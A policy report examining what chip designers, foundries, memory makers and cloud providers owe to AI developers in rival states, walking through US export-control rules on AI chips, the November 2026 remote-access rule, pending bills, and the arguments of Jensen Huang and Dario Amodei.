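# What Cloud and Chip Suppliers Owe to AI Developers in Rival States

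## Who supplies computing power, and what it means to owe something to a customer

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run their models, and they either buy it as chips or rent it from a data center. Few companies can provide it. In this report, a supplier is any company that builds chipmaking machines, designs or makes chips, or owns data centers and rents them out. Suppliers' customers and would-be customers include rival developers, which are AI developers headquartered in a state that the supplier's home government treats as an adversary. The most common case is an American supplier and a Chinese developer.

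Governments forbid some of this trade and often change the rules. Suppliers, officials and researchers disagree about whether a supplier owes such a customer refusal, ordinary service, a promise of neutrality, or conditional service. The answer depends partly on facts about the industry, such as how long a customer could manage without a given supplier, and partly on what "owe" means.

### Why training and running a model both take compute

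Training sets a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. The developer passes text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An H100, a data center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take one H100 about 16,000 years, or 100,000 of them about two months. It would take longer in practice because no real run keeps every chip at its peak speed.

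Running a model, which engineers call inference, costs far less per use than training it. But every reply requires new computation, so the total cost grows with the number of users. The same hardware can do both, and Nvidia markets the H100 for training and inference. Developers also use computing power for research, meaning the experiments that come before a large training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks research as a separate use.

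The harm from a supplier's refusal to provide computing power depends on whether it interrupts training or inference. A developer without compute for training keeps its present models but falls behind on the next ones. If it loses its inference capacity, it can no longer serve its current customers.

### The chain from chip-making machines to rented chips

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and Tom's Hardware reports that no other company sells them. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists makers of both advanced processors and advanced memory among the users of these machines. The company sold 535 systems of all types that year and took in €32.7 billion. If ASML refused to sell to a chipmaker, the chipmaker could not add advanced capacity, but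 developers would feel the loss only when the missing production lines should have opened. ASML also services the machines it has sold, so refusing service would eventually affect factories that are already running.

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share to be 44% in 2026 under a wider definition that includes companies making chips of their own design. The narrower definition is more informative for AI because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on advanced foundries, of which TSMC is the leading one. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processor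 and memory.

A chip designer that TSMC turned away could use another foundry, though not quickly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, 2 nanometers, to market before TSMC did, but it also finds that leading-edge capacity is short across the industry. TrendForce likewise reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5/4-nanometer lines are full. When its lines are full, a foundry that drops a customer can probably sell the same slot to another, and taking on a new customer means making someone else wait.

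Memory is the least familiar step. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which S&P Global (2026) describes as a premium, high-performance form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it must do almost 600 operations on each byte to stay busy. Slower memory would leave it idle more often. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix with 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung with 33% and Micron with 18% (the figures are rounded). CXMT, a Chinese firm, had reached 10% of the market for DRAM as a whole, up from 4% a year earlier, but does not appear in the high-bandwidth table. If all three suppliers refused to sell to a chip designer, it could be left with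 finished processors but no adequate memory for them.

Chip design is where most of the public argument takes place. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the remainder. A tally for the last quarter of 2025 on the data-graphics site Voronoi converts each company's shipments into the equivalent number of H100s:

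| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The Huawei figure is the least certain. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's shipments too literally. There is a separate dispute over how many chips Chinese firms can make and whether restrictions push them to make more. If Nvidia refuses to sell to a developer, the developer can buy other chips, but in smaller numbers, and has to adapt programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

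The companies that rent out compute are at the end of the supply chain. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and China's Alibaba at 4% each and the AI specialist CoreWeave at 2%. Those shares cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the spending, so chip ownership is a better guide to who holds AI compute. Epoch AI calculates, from data that miss some owners, that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies don't rent all of it out, because they also train and run their own models.

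A cloud company can cut off a customer faster than any other supplier in the chain because it still holds the chips. Nvidia cannot easily take back a processor it has sold, whereas a cloud company can close an account and stop the customer's work the same day. But cloud computing is also easier to replace than chipmaking equipment, since the customer may be able to rent another data center, at a price, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

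Two more features of the supply chain complicate the question of duty. The chain crosses borders, so "the supplier's own state" means the Netherlands for ASML, Taiwan for TSMC, South Korea for SK Hynix and the United States for Nvidia. Suppliers also often have a stake in the competition between developers. Google designs chips, rents them out and competes with the developers who rent them. According to ASML, it invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and holds about 11% of the company. A supplier with such a stake may have commercial reasons for refusing a customer even when it cites national security.

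### How export controls describe a chip and a customer

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licenses for AI chips. An export that requires a license can still be approved. Officials may review applications case by case, or they may apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

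Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and sometimes the use. The regulations sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, according to The National Law Review (2026). The Entity List names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license, whatever the general rule for their country, so a Chinese company can be subject to both sets of restrictions.

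For the item, regulators needed a number that would sort powerful AI chips from ordinary ones. They use total processing performance, or TPP, which the rule in the Federal Register (2023) defines as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic calculation in AI models. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

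Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the calculation when enough of the numbers are zero, and a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that the rate is half as high without it. US rules count only the rate without sparsity, which is 1,979. The advertised rate already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so 1,979 stands for 2 × MacTOPS, and

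TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The calculation at 16 bits gives the same answer, because the H100 works half as fast on numbers twice as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one is used.

The 2023 rule placed a data center chip in its most tightly controlled class if its TPP was 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H100's score. A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. It puts a chip in the same class if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters is at least 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a ratio of about 19. Newer chips exceed the 4,800 threshold by much more. The National Law Review gives approximate TPPs of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so two chips with the same TPP can differ considerably in how well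 they run a model.

A rival developer that cannot buy such a chip may still try to use one. The National Law Review describes three routes. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, without owning them. Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or place that the license or the law does not allow. In the third route, a developer or its partners design a chip at home and have a foreign foundry make it. Each route involves a different supplier, who needs to know something about the customer to notice what is happening. Know your customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

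### Where a duty comes from, what it requires and who can claim it

People often mean different things when they say that a supplier "owes" something. Some of their disagreements disappear once they specify where the duty comes from, what it requires and to whom the supplier owes it.

Law, contract and morality can each create a duty. Law binds a supplier whether or not it agrees, but the supplier may not learn what the law requires until after it has acted. In November 2026 US officials declared that renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies had violated existing rules since 2023, although much of the industry had thought the practice was legal. A contract binds a supplier because the supplier made a promise, and contracts matter most in the rental business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts.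 A contract usually cannot compel a supplier to do what the law forbids. Moral duties cover what law and contract leave open. For example, a supplier may have good reason to think that its chips will help someone do serious harm, even when the sale is legal and the contract sound.

What a supplier may owe comes down to four things:

- **To refuse.** The supplier withholds chips, machines, service or access.
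- **To serve.** It supplies the customer and goes on supplying it.
- **To do no hidden harm.** It does not secretly weaken the product, build in a way to disable it, or pass the customer's data to others.
- **To give notice.** It warns the customer before it stops, early enough for the customer to move its work elsewhere.

A supplier cannot both refuse and serve the same customer for the same product, but it can meet or breach the other two duties in either case. A cloud company can end a contract with a developer in a rival state and still give ninety days' warning and return the developer's data intact, and a chip company can keep selling to a developer while concealing a flaw in its chips.

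A supplier may owe something to its customer, to its own state, or to third parties. Third parties include people whom a rival developer's models might injure and also the businesses, hospitals and students who use those models, so their claims count both for and against supplying the developer. A duty to refuse a customer is almost never owed to that customer, so those who defend it must explain who else has a claim and why it outweighs the customer's.

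The concentration of the industry strengthens the arguments both for and against refusing service. When a hundred firms sell the same thing, one firm's refusal achieves little and does the customer little harm. When only three firms sell it, or one, a refusal may hold a rival back, but it also leaves the customer with nowhere else to go, which is the usual reason for saying that a provider must not cut people off at will.

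The five main views differ on all of these points.

- **Obedience to the law** makes legal duty to the state decisive: the supplier refuses where the rules require it and is otherwise free to sell.
- **Refusal beyond the law** holds that the supplier has a moral duty, to its own state and to third parties, to withhold compute from rival developers even when a sale is legal.
- **Continued sales** holds that the supplier should serve rival developers wherever it lawfully can, mainly because its own state gains when rivals depend on its technology.
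- **Neutral and dependable service** puts the customer first, and asks the supplier to keep its promises, do no hidden harm and give notice, whatever the customer's nationality.
- **Access by conduct** makes service or refusal depend on how a developer behaves, at home or abroad, because the supplier's main duty is to the third parties whom dangerous conduct would hurt.

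## The view that suppliers owe obedience to the law, and what United States law requires

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, stated this view most plainly on December 3, 2026, when senators questioned him about reports that smugglers had moved his company's chips to China. He wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." He also told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter to American innovation. He treated the duty to comply as separate from these policy preferences and binding whatever the government decides.

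AMD takes a similar position. When the press asked about its licenses to sell in China, a spokesperson said the company complies with US export law (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*).

For a supplier that accepts this view, most decisions depend on whether the chip needs a license, whether the customer may have it, and whether the government has approved the sale. A company that ships a chip to a Chinese developer meets its duty if it has the required license and breaches that duty if it doesn't, even when the developer plans a harmless use.

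### The case for leaving the decision to governments

The main argument for this view is that politicians should make foreign policy, including deciding which countries are adversaries, because voters can remove them. Only shareholders can remove a chip company's directors. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, so if the company chose for itself which countries could train advanced models, it would hold a power that no electorate had given it.

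Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, made part of this argument at the hearing. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott calls national security the preeminent function of government and tells Huang that following the law has never been optional. But he also asks for more than compliance when he says, "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable," since allegiance might require a company to turn down a sale that the law permits.

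Governments also know things that suppliers don't. Huang testified that he had not believed that Megaspeed, a large Singaporean customer, was diverting chips to China, or that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset. He said the government never gave him a defensive briefing about her. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was an asset, according to a New York Times report described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. China denies it. An intelligence service can learn who is behind a customer in ways that a sales department can't, but this helps the supplier only if officials share what they know or write it into a rule.

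A further argument is that the law also binds competitors. If Nvidia alone refused a developer, AMD could take the order, and Nvidia would lose money without keeping chips from anyone, whereas a license requirement applies to both companies.

The accountability is weaker in practice than the argument suggests. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licenses, can change its rules without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. Its rules also bind companies abroad, such as data center operators in Malaysia, whose owners and neighbors cannot vote in American elections. These companies' obedience to US law needs another justification, perhaps that they accepted the conditions when they bought American chips.

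### From the October 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has been tightening its chip controls on China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The present system dates from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a license requirement for advanced AI chips going anywhere in China. A chip counted as advanced only if it met thresholds for both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a chip that computed just as fast but communicated more slowly could fall outside the requirement.

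The 2023 revision closed that gap. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes how the bureau dropped the interconnect test and added a test based on a chip's TPP divided by its area. The bureau also extended the license requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval. It applied a presumption of denial to China, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5. According to the Federal Register notice, the purpose was to limit China's ability to get technology for modernizing its military.

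The 2023 revision also required sellers to get a license before supplying any controlled chip "to or for" a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the chip was going. The word "for" became important three years later.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers and controlled the unreleased parameters of some closed models. It exempted small orders, allowing a customer to receive 26,900,000 of total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted at the time that exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not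 enforce it, but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory and the same TPP of 15,832. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China or Macau.

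A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The rule limits bandwidth separately because TPP doesn't measure memory performance. AMD's MI325X meets both limits, though its TPP of 20,919 is just under the cap. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

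The exporter then has to certify several things:

- **American customers come first.** The sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, and making the chips will not take foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- **Volume stays under a cap.** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
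- **The use is allowed.** The existing bans on military and other prohibited uses and users still apply.
- **The buyer screens its own users.** The recipient will run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **An outside laboratory tests the chips.** The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch.

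The volume cap limits shipments to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau, or one third of the combined total.

An exporter that meets every condition gets a review, but approval is not guaranteed. The presumption of denial still applies to chips above the limits and to qualifying chips for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. As a result, a Chinese developer may have a fair chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai but almost none of getting the same chips for one in Singapore.

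A supplier that obeys the rule cannot treat its customers equally, because it must put American orders ahead of Chinese ones.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad

Many exporters had lost track of which rules were in force. When the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement into the new rule's section of the regulations. Four months later it announced it would not enforce the new rule. A company could easily conclude that the older requirement had lapsed too.

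On May 31, 2026, the bureau corrected that impression. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that the pause covered only requirements introduced in 2025. Suppliers had needed a license since November 2023 to sell controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's branch in Singapore, Malaysia or the Emirates, and they still needed one during the pause. The bureau directed companies that had made such sales to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own violations.

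It also let bona fide data center operators who already had the chips, and who otherwise complied with the regulations, keep using and servicing them "until further notice", which came less than six months later.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese developers who could not buy the best chips could rent them from data centers in other countries. The bureau released a rule against the practice on November 16, effective three days later. Its two main parts are a control on what data centers do with chips and a license requirement for five countries.

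Under the first part, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere outside the United States, that gives D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. For H100s the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 chips fall just under it and 758 exceed it. With newer chips the number is smaller: The National Law Review calculates 334 for the B200 and 223 for the B300. The threshold is less than half the yearly allowance per customer in the AI Diffusion Rule. It also counts capacity across linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources or workloads as one system, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a job between two buildings.

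The threshold is far too low for training a leading model. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 757 H100s about 21 years at peak speed. But that many chips could serve a model to many users or support small experiments.

An older control, from 2023, may apply below the threshold. According to the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau reads it as covering a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a covered company, with primary meaning more than 50% of total compute. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a new data center in Japan that has no other chips and plans to rent some of them to one Chinese developer:

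| H100s rented to the developer | Aggregate TPP | Share of the data center | Does the seller need a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.3 million | 40% | No |
| 700 | 11.1 million | 70% | Yes, under the older control |
| 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Yes, under both controls |

The seller is liable only if it has "knowledge" of the data center's plans. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge under these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller has to collect information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether D:5 or Macau persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

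Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a license may be necessary even when the customer who signs the rental contract is permitted, if that customer uses the compute to train or provide models for a Chinese company. The bureau made an exception for compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks products for online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

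The control also applies after the sale. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the operator needs a license for the change of use. According to a second National Law Review article on the rule (2026), sellers must warn their buyers of this. Operators who were already providing such access have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue. The bureau will review applications case by case, so a developer in a rival state whose service depends on rented chips will have to wait for a decision or start moving its work.

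The other main part of the rule now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a heightened risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, the product, the quantity and the destination. So an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company still needs a license if it rents too much of the data center to Chinese developers.

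The bureau also tightened the rules for foundries. A foundry now needs a license to export certain advanced chips to any destination if it made them for a designer the bureau has neither approved nor authorized.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so the bureau cannot use its power to license exports to control the chip's rental. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Southeast Asia could try to rent chips in the United States instead.

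### Whether the bureau may regulate a service, and whether renting was already illegal

Congress gave the bureau authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out compute seems to fall outside that authority, because it is a service and the customer never receives the chip. The bureau used to agree. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The bureau also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote use, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed a new statute, which is reasonable, though agencies sometimes ask for a law only to remove doubt about a power they already have.

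The bureau argues that it is still regulating chips. American rules still apply to a chip after export, and the bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer. The text of the rule calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This argument is strongest when a seller knows at shipment that a Chinese developer will use the chips, and weaker when an operator that has owned its chips for two years takes on a new customer without moving them. WilmerHale also observes that the bureau does not specifically identify which prohibition the licenses for existing services would lift.

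In its *News and Updates* (2026), the bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

The bureau also maintains that renting to Chinese companies was already illegal in some cases. It argues that, under the 2023 wording, a chip installed in Malaysia so that a Chinese company can use it is a chip "for" that company. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban and mocks it. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute, the bureau's published advice suggested that such rentals were legal, and in 2025 officials indicated that they would not enforce AI model restrictions that would limit them.

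The answer probably differs by data center. Lawyers for an operator that built a facility for a single Chinese tenant had reason to worry about the word "for" from 2023 onward. An operator that rented a tenth of its chips to a Chinese developer would seem to fall outside even the bureau's present reading, which uses a 50% test. The bureau nonetheless says companies that broke the older requirement should report themselves.

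All of this complicates the duty to "comply fully", because a supplier must first decide which reading of the law to follow. A supplier that follows the cautious reading loses sales, but a mistake can bring a large penalty. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The shipments dated from 2021 and 2022, and the penalty was twice their value, the most the statute allows.

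### What Congress may change

Several bills would turn parts of this policy into statute or go beyond it. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defense bill, after Scott gave the last approval needed. As of her report, Congress had not voted on the final package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three have a good chance of becoming law.

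| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips overseas | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defense bill |
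| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking tools for China, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US controls abroad | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Authorize the Commerce Department to license remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House; not law |

The original version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would have given Congress 30 days to block individual licenses (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that the revised bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, but Eastland later reported that the ban would last at least 18 months.

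Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current one allows it with American permission.

If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes with its remote-access provisions, it will give the bureau some of the authority that critics say it lacks. It will not settle whether earlier rentals were illegal, but it will strengthen the case for obedience, because a rule that Congress has voted on has a better claim to democratic authority than one that an agency issued without first inviting comments.

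### When suppliers help to write the rules

The case for obedience assumes that the government makes its decision independently of the supplier. The recent history of chip controls gives some reason to doubt that.

On December 3, 2025, a year before his testimony, Huang met Trump and then held a separate closed-door meeting with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before suppliers could sell them to countries such as China. According to Briefs, Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But he called the bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress left the act out of that year's defense bill. Five days after the meetings, Trump announced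 the H200 decision, which Lau and colleagues say followed months of lobbying by Huang.

Senator Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, confronted Huang about this at the 2026 hearing. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat a principle Huang now endorsed. Huang replied that he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details.

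Nvidia also gave input on the conditions for selling the H200. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company its proposed terms, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, for their edits. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. This account comes from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is not clear whether the department adopted any of the changes. In a statement carried by Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie* (2026), the department said that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the final conditions were rigorous.

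Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the bureau had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

None of this shows that a supplier broke the law. But a company that helped shape a rule cannot then present it as somebody else's judgment. If Nvidia persuades the government to allow a sale and then defends the sale by saying the government allowed it, Nvidia is relying partly on its own opinion.

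Defenders of the view can fairly reply that companies in a democracy may argue for the laws they want, and that officials who set limits on memory bandwidth need to hear from people who build chips. In their view, the duty to comply applies when a company loses the argument. Suppliers have lost some important ones. Nvidia and AMD did not win general freedom to sell to China, and if the defense bill passes with its new provisions, Congress will also have barred sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

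The reply holds only if suppliers tell lawmakers the truth. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Whichever of them is right, deferring to officials is reasonable only because they judge independently, and they can't do that if they rely on a supplier's account of the facts. So anyone who takes this view should also accept that suppliers owe the government candor, including about facts that would hurt their sales.

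### When the law keeps changing

In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists an extension of that suspension. Under the 2023 rule, the Emirates needed licenses for advanced chips. In July 2026 the bureau dropped this requirement for the country's government and certain companies, in line with an AI cooperation framework that the United States and the Emirates had signed in May 2025. License applications for H200 sales to Chinese buyers went from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review in a single day.

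A fair objection to this view is that it can make a sale wrong on January 14 and acceptable on January 15, though neither the chip nor the customer has changed. Any danger from a Chinese developer's use of H200s would be the same on both days. Chips also last for years, so a supplier that lawfully ships H200s this year would have no way to recall them if Congress banned such sales next year.

On this view, someone has to decide, and elected officials have a better right to do so than a company with revenue at stake, even if the law tracks danger imperfectly. Officials change the rules partly because they learn more and partly because voters and legislators push them, which is how accountability ought to work. A supplier's own policy would not necessarily be steadier, as Huang's changing position on priority for American customers suggests.

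This answer is persuasive about who should decide, but it gives customers little protection. A developer whose service runs on rented chips may have 90 days to replace them because of a dispute between agencies in another country. If the supplier owes only obedience to the law, it need not warn the developer earlier or help it move.

A supplier that looks only to the law also has no guidance where the law has a gap. Under the November rule, a cloud company needs a license to rent 758 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese developer, but it could rent the same developer 10,000 of them in Virginia without one. Under Huang's principle, closing that gap is up to the government, and the company may take the business until then. Anyone who thinks the larger rental is more dangerous will want the supplier to refuse it now.

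## The view that suppliers should refuse rival developers even where the law allows sales

On this view, a cloud company that could lawfully rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese developer should turn the developer away, and so should a chip designer with a license to sell it H200s. The license means only that the government will allow the sale. The supplier still has to ask what the customer, or the customer's government, will do with the compute.

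The argument has four premises:

1. Compute is a decisive input to advanced AI.
2. A rival state can direct its developers' work to military or repressive ends, whatever the developers themselves want.
3. The supplier can foresee this.
4. It is wrong to supply a decisive means to serious harm that one can foresee, unless the sale does enough good to justify the risk.

If all four are true, a sale can be lawful and still wrong. Most of the public debate concerns the first three.

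### Why compute matters, and who controls the developer

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has made the fullest case for this view. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. Amodei disagreed with people who took this to mean that chips mattered less than they had thought. He argued that the country with more chips still has the advantage, because better models are worth so much that companies spend the savings from more efficient training on larger training runs. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but probably not a million.

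Amodei expected that if China got millions of chips, it would match the United States in AI and then put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, he expected the United States and its allies to lead for a while, and thought they might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips", chipmaking tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He had already made the North Korea comparison in an interview at Davos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison makes more sense as a forecast of what AI will soon be able to do than as a description of an H200,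 which can run a shopping site as easily as a weapons simulation. It will not persuade people who doubt the forecast.

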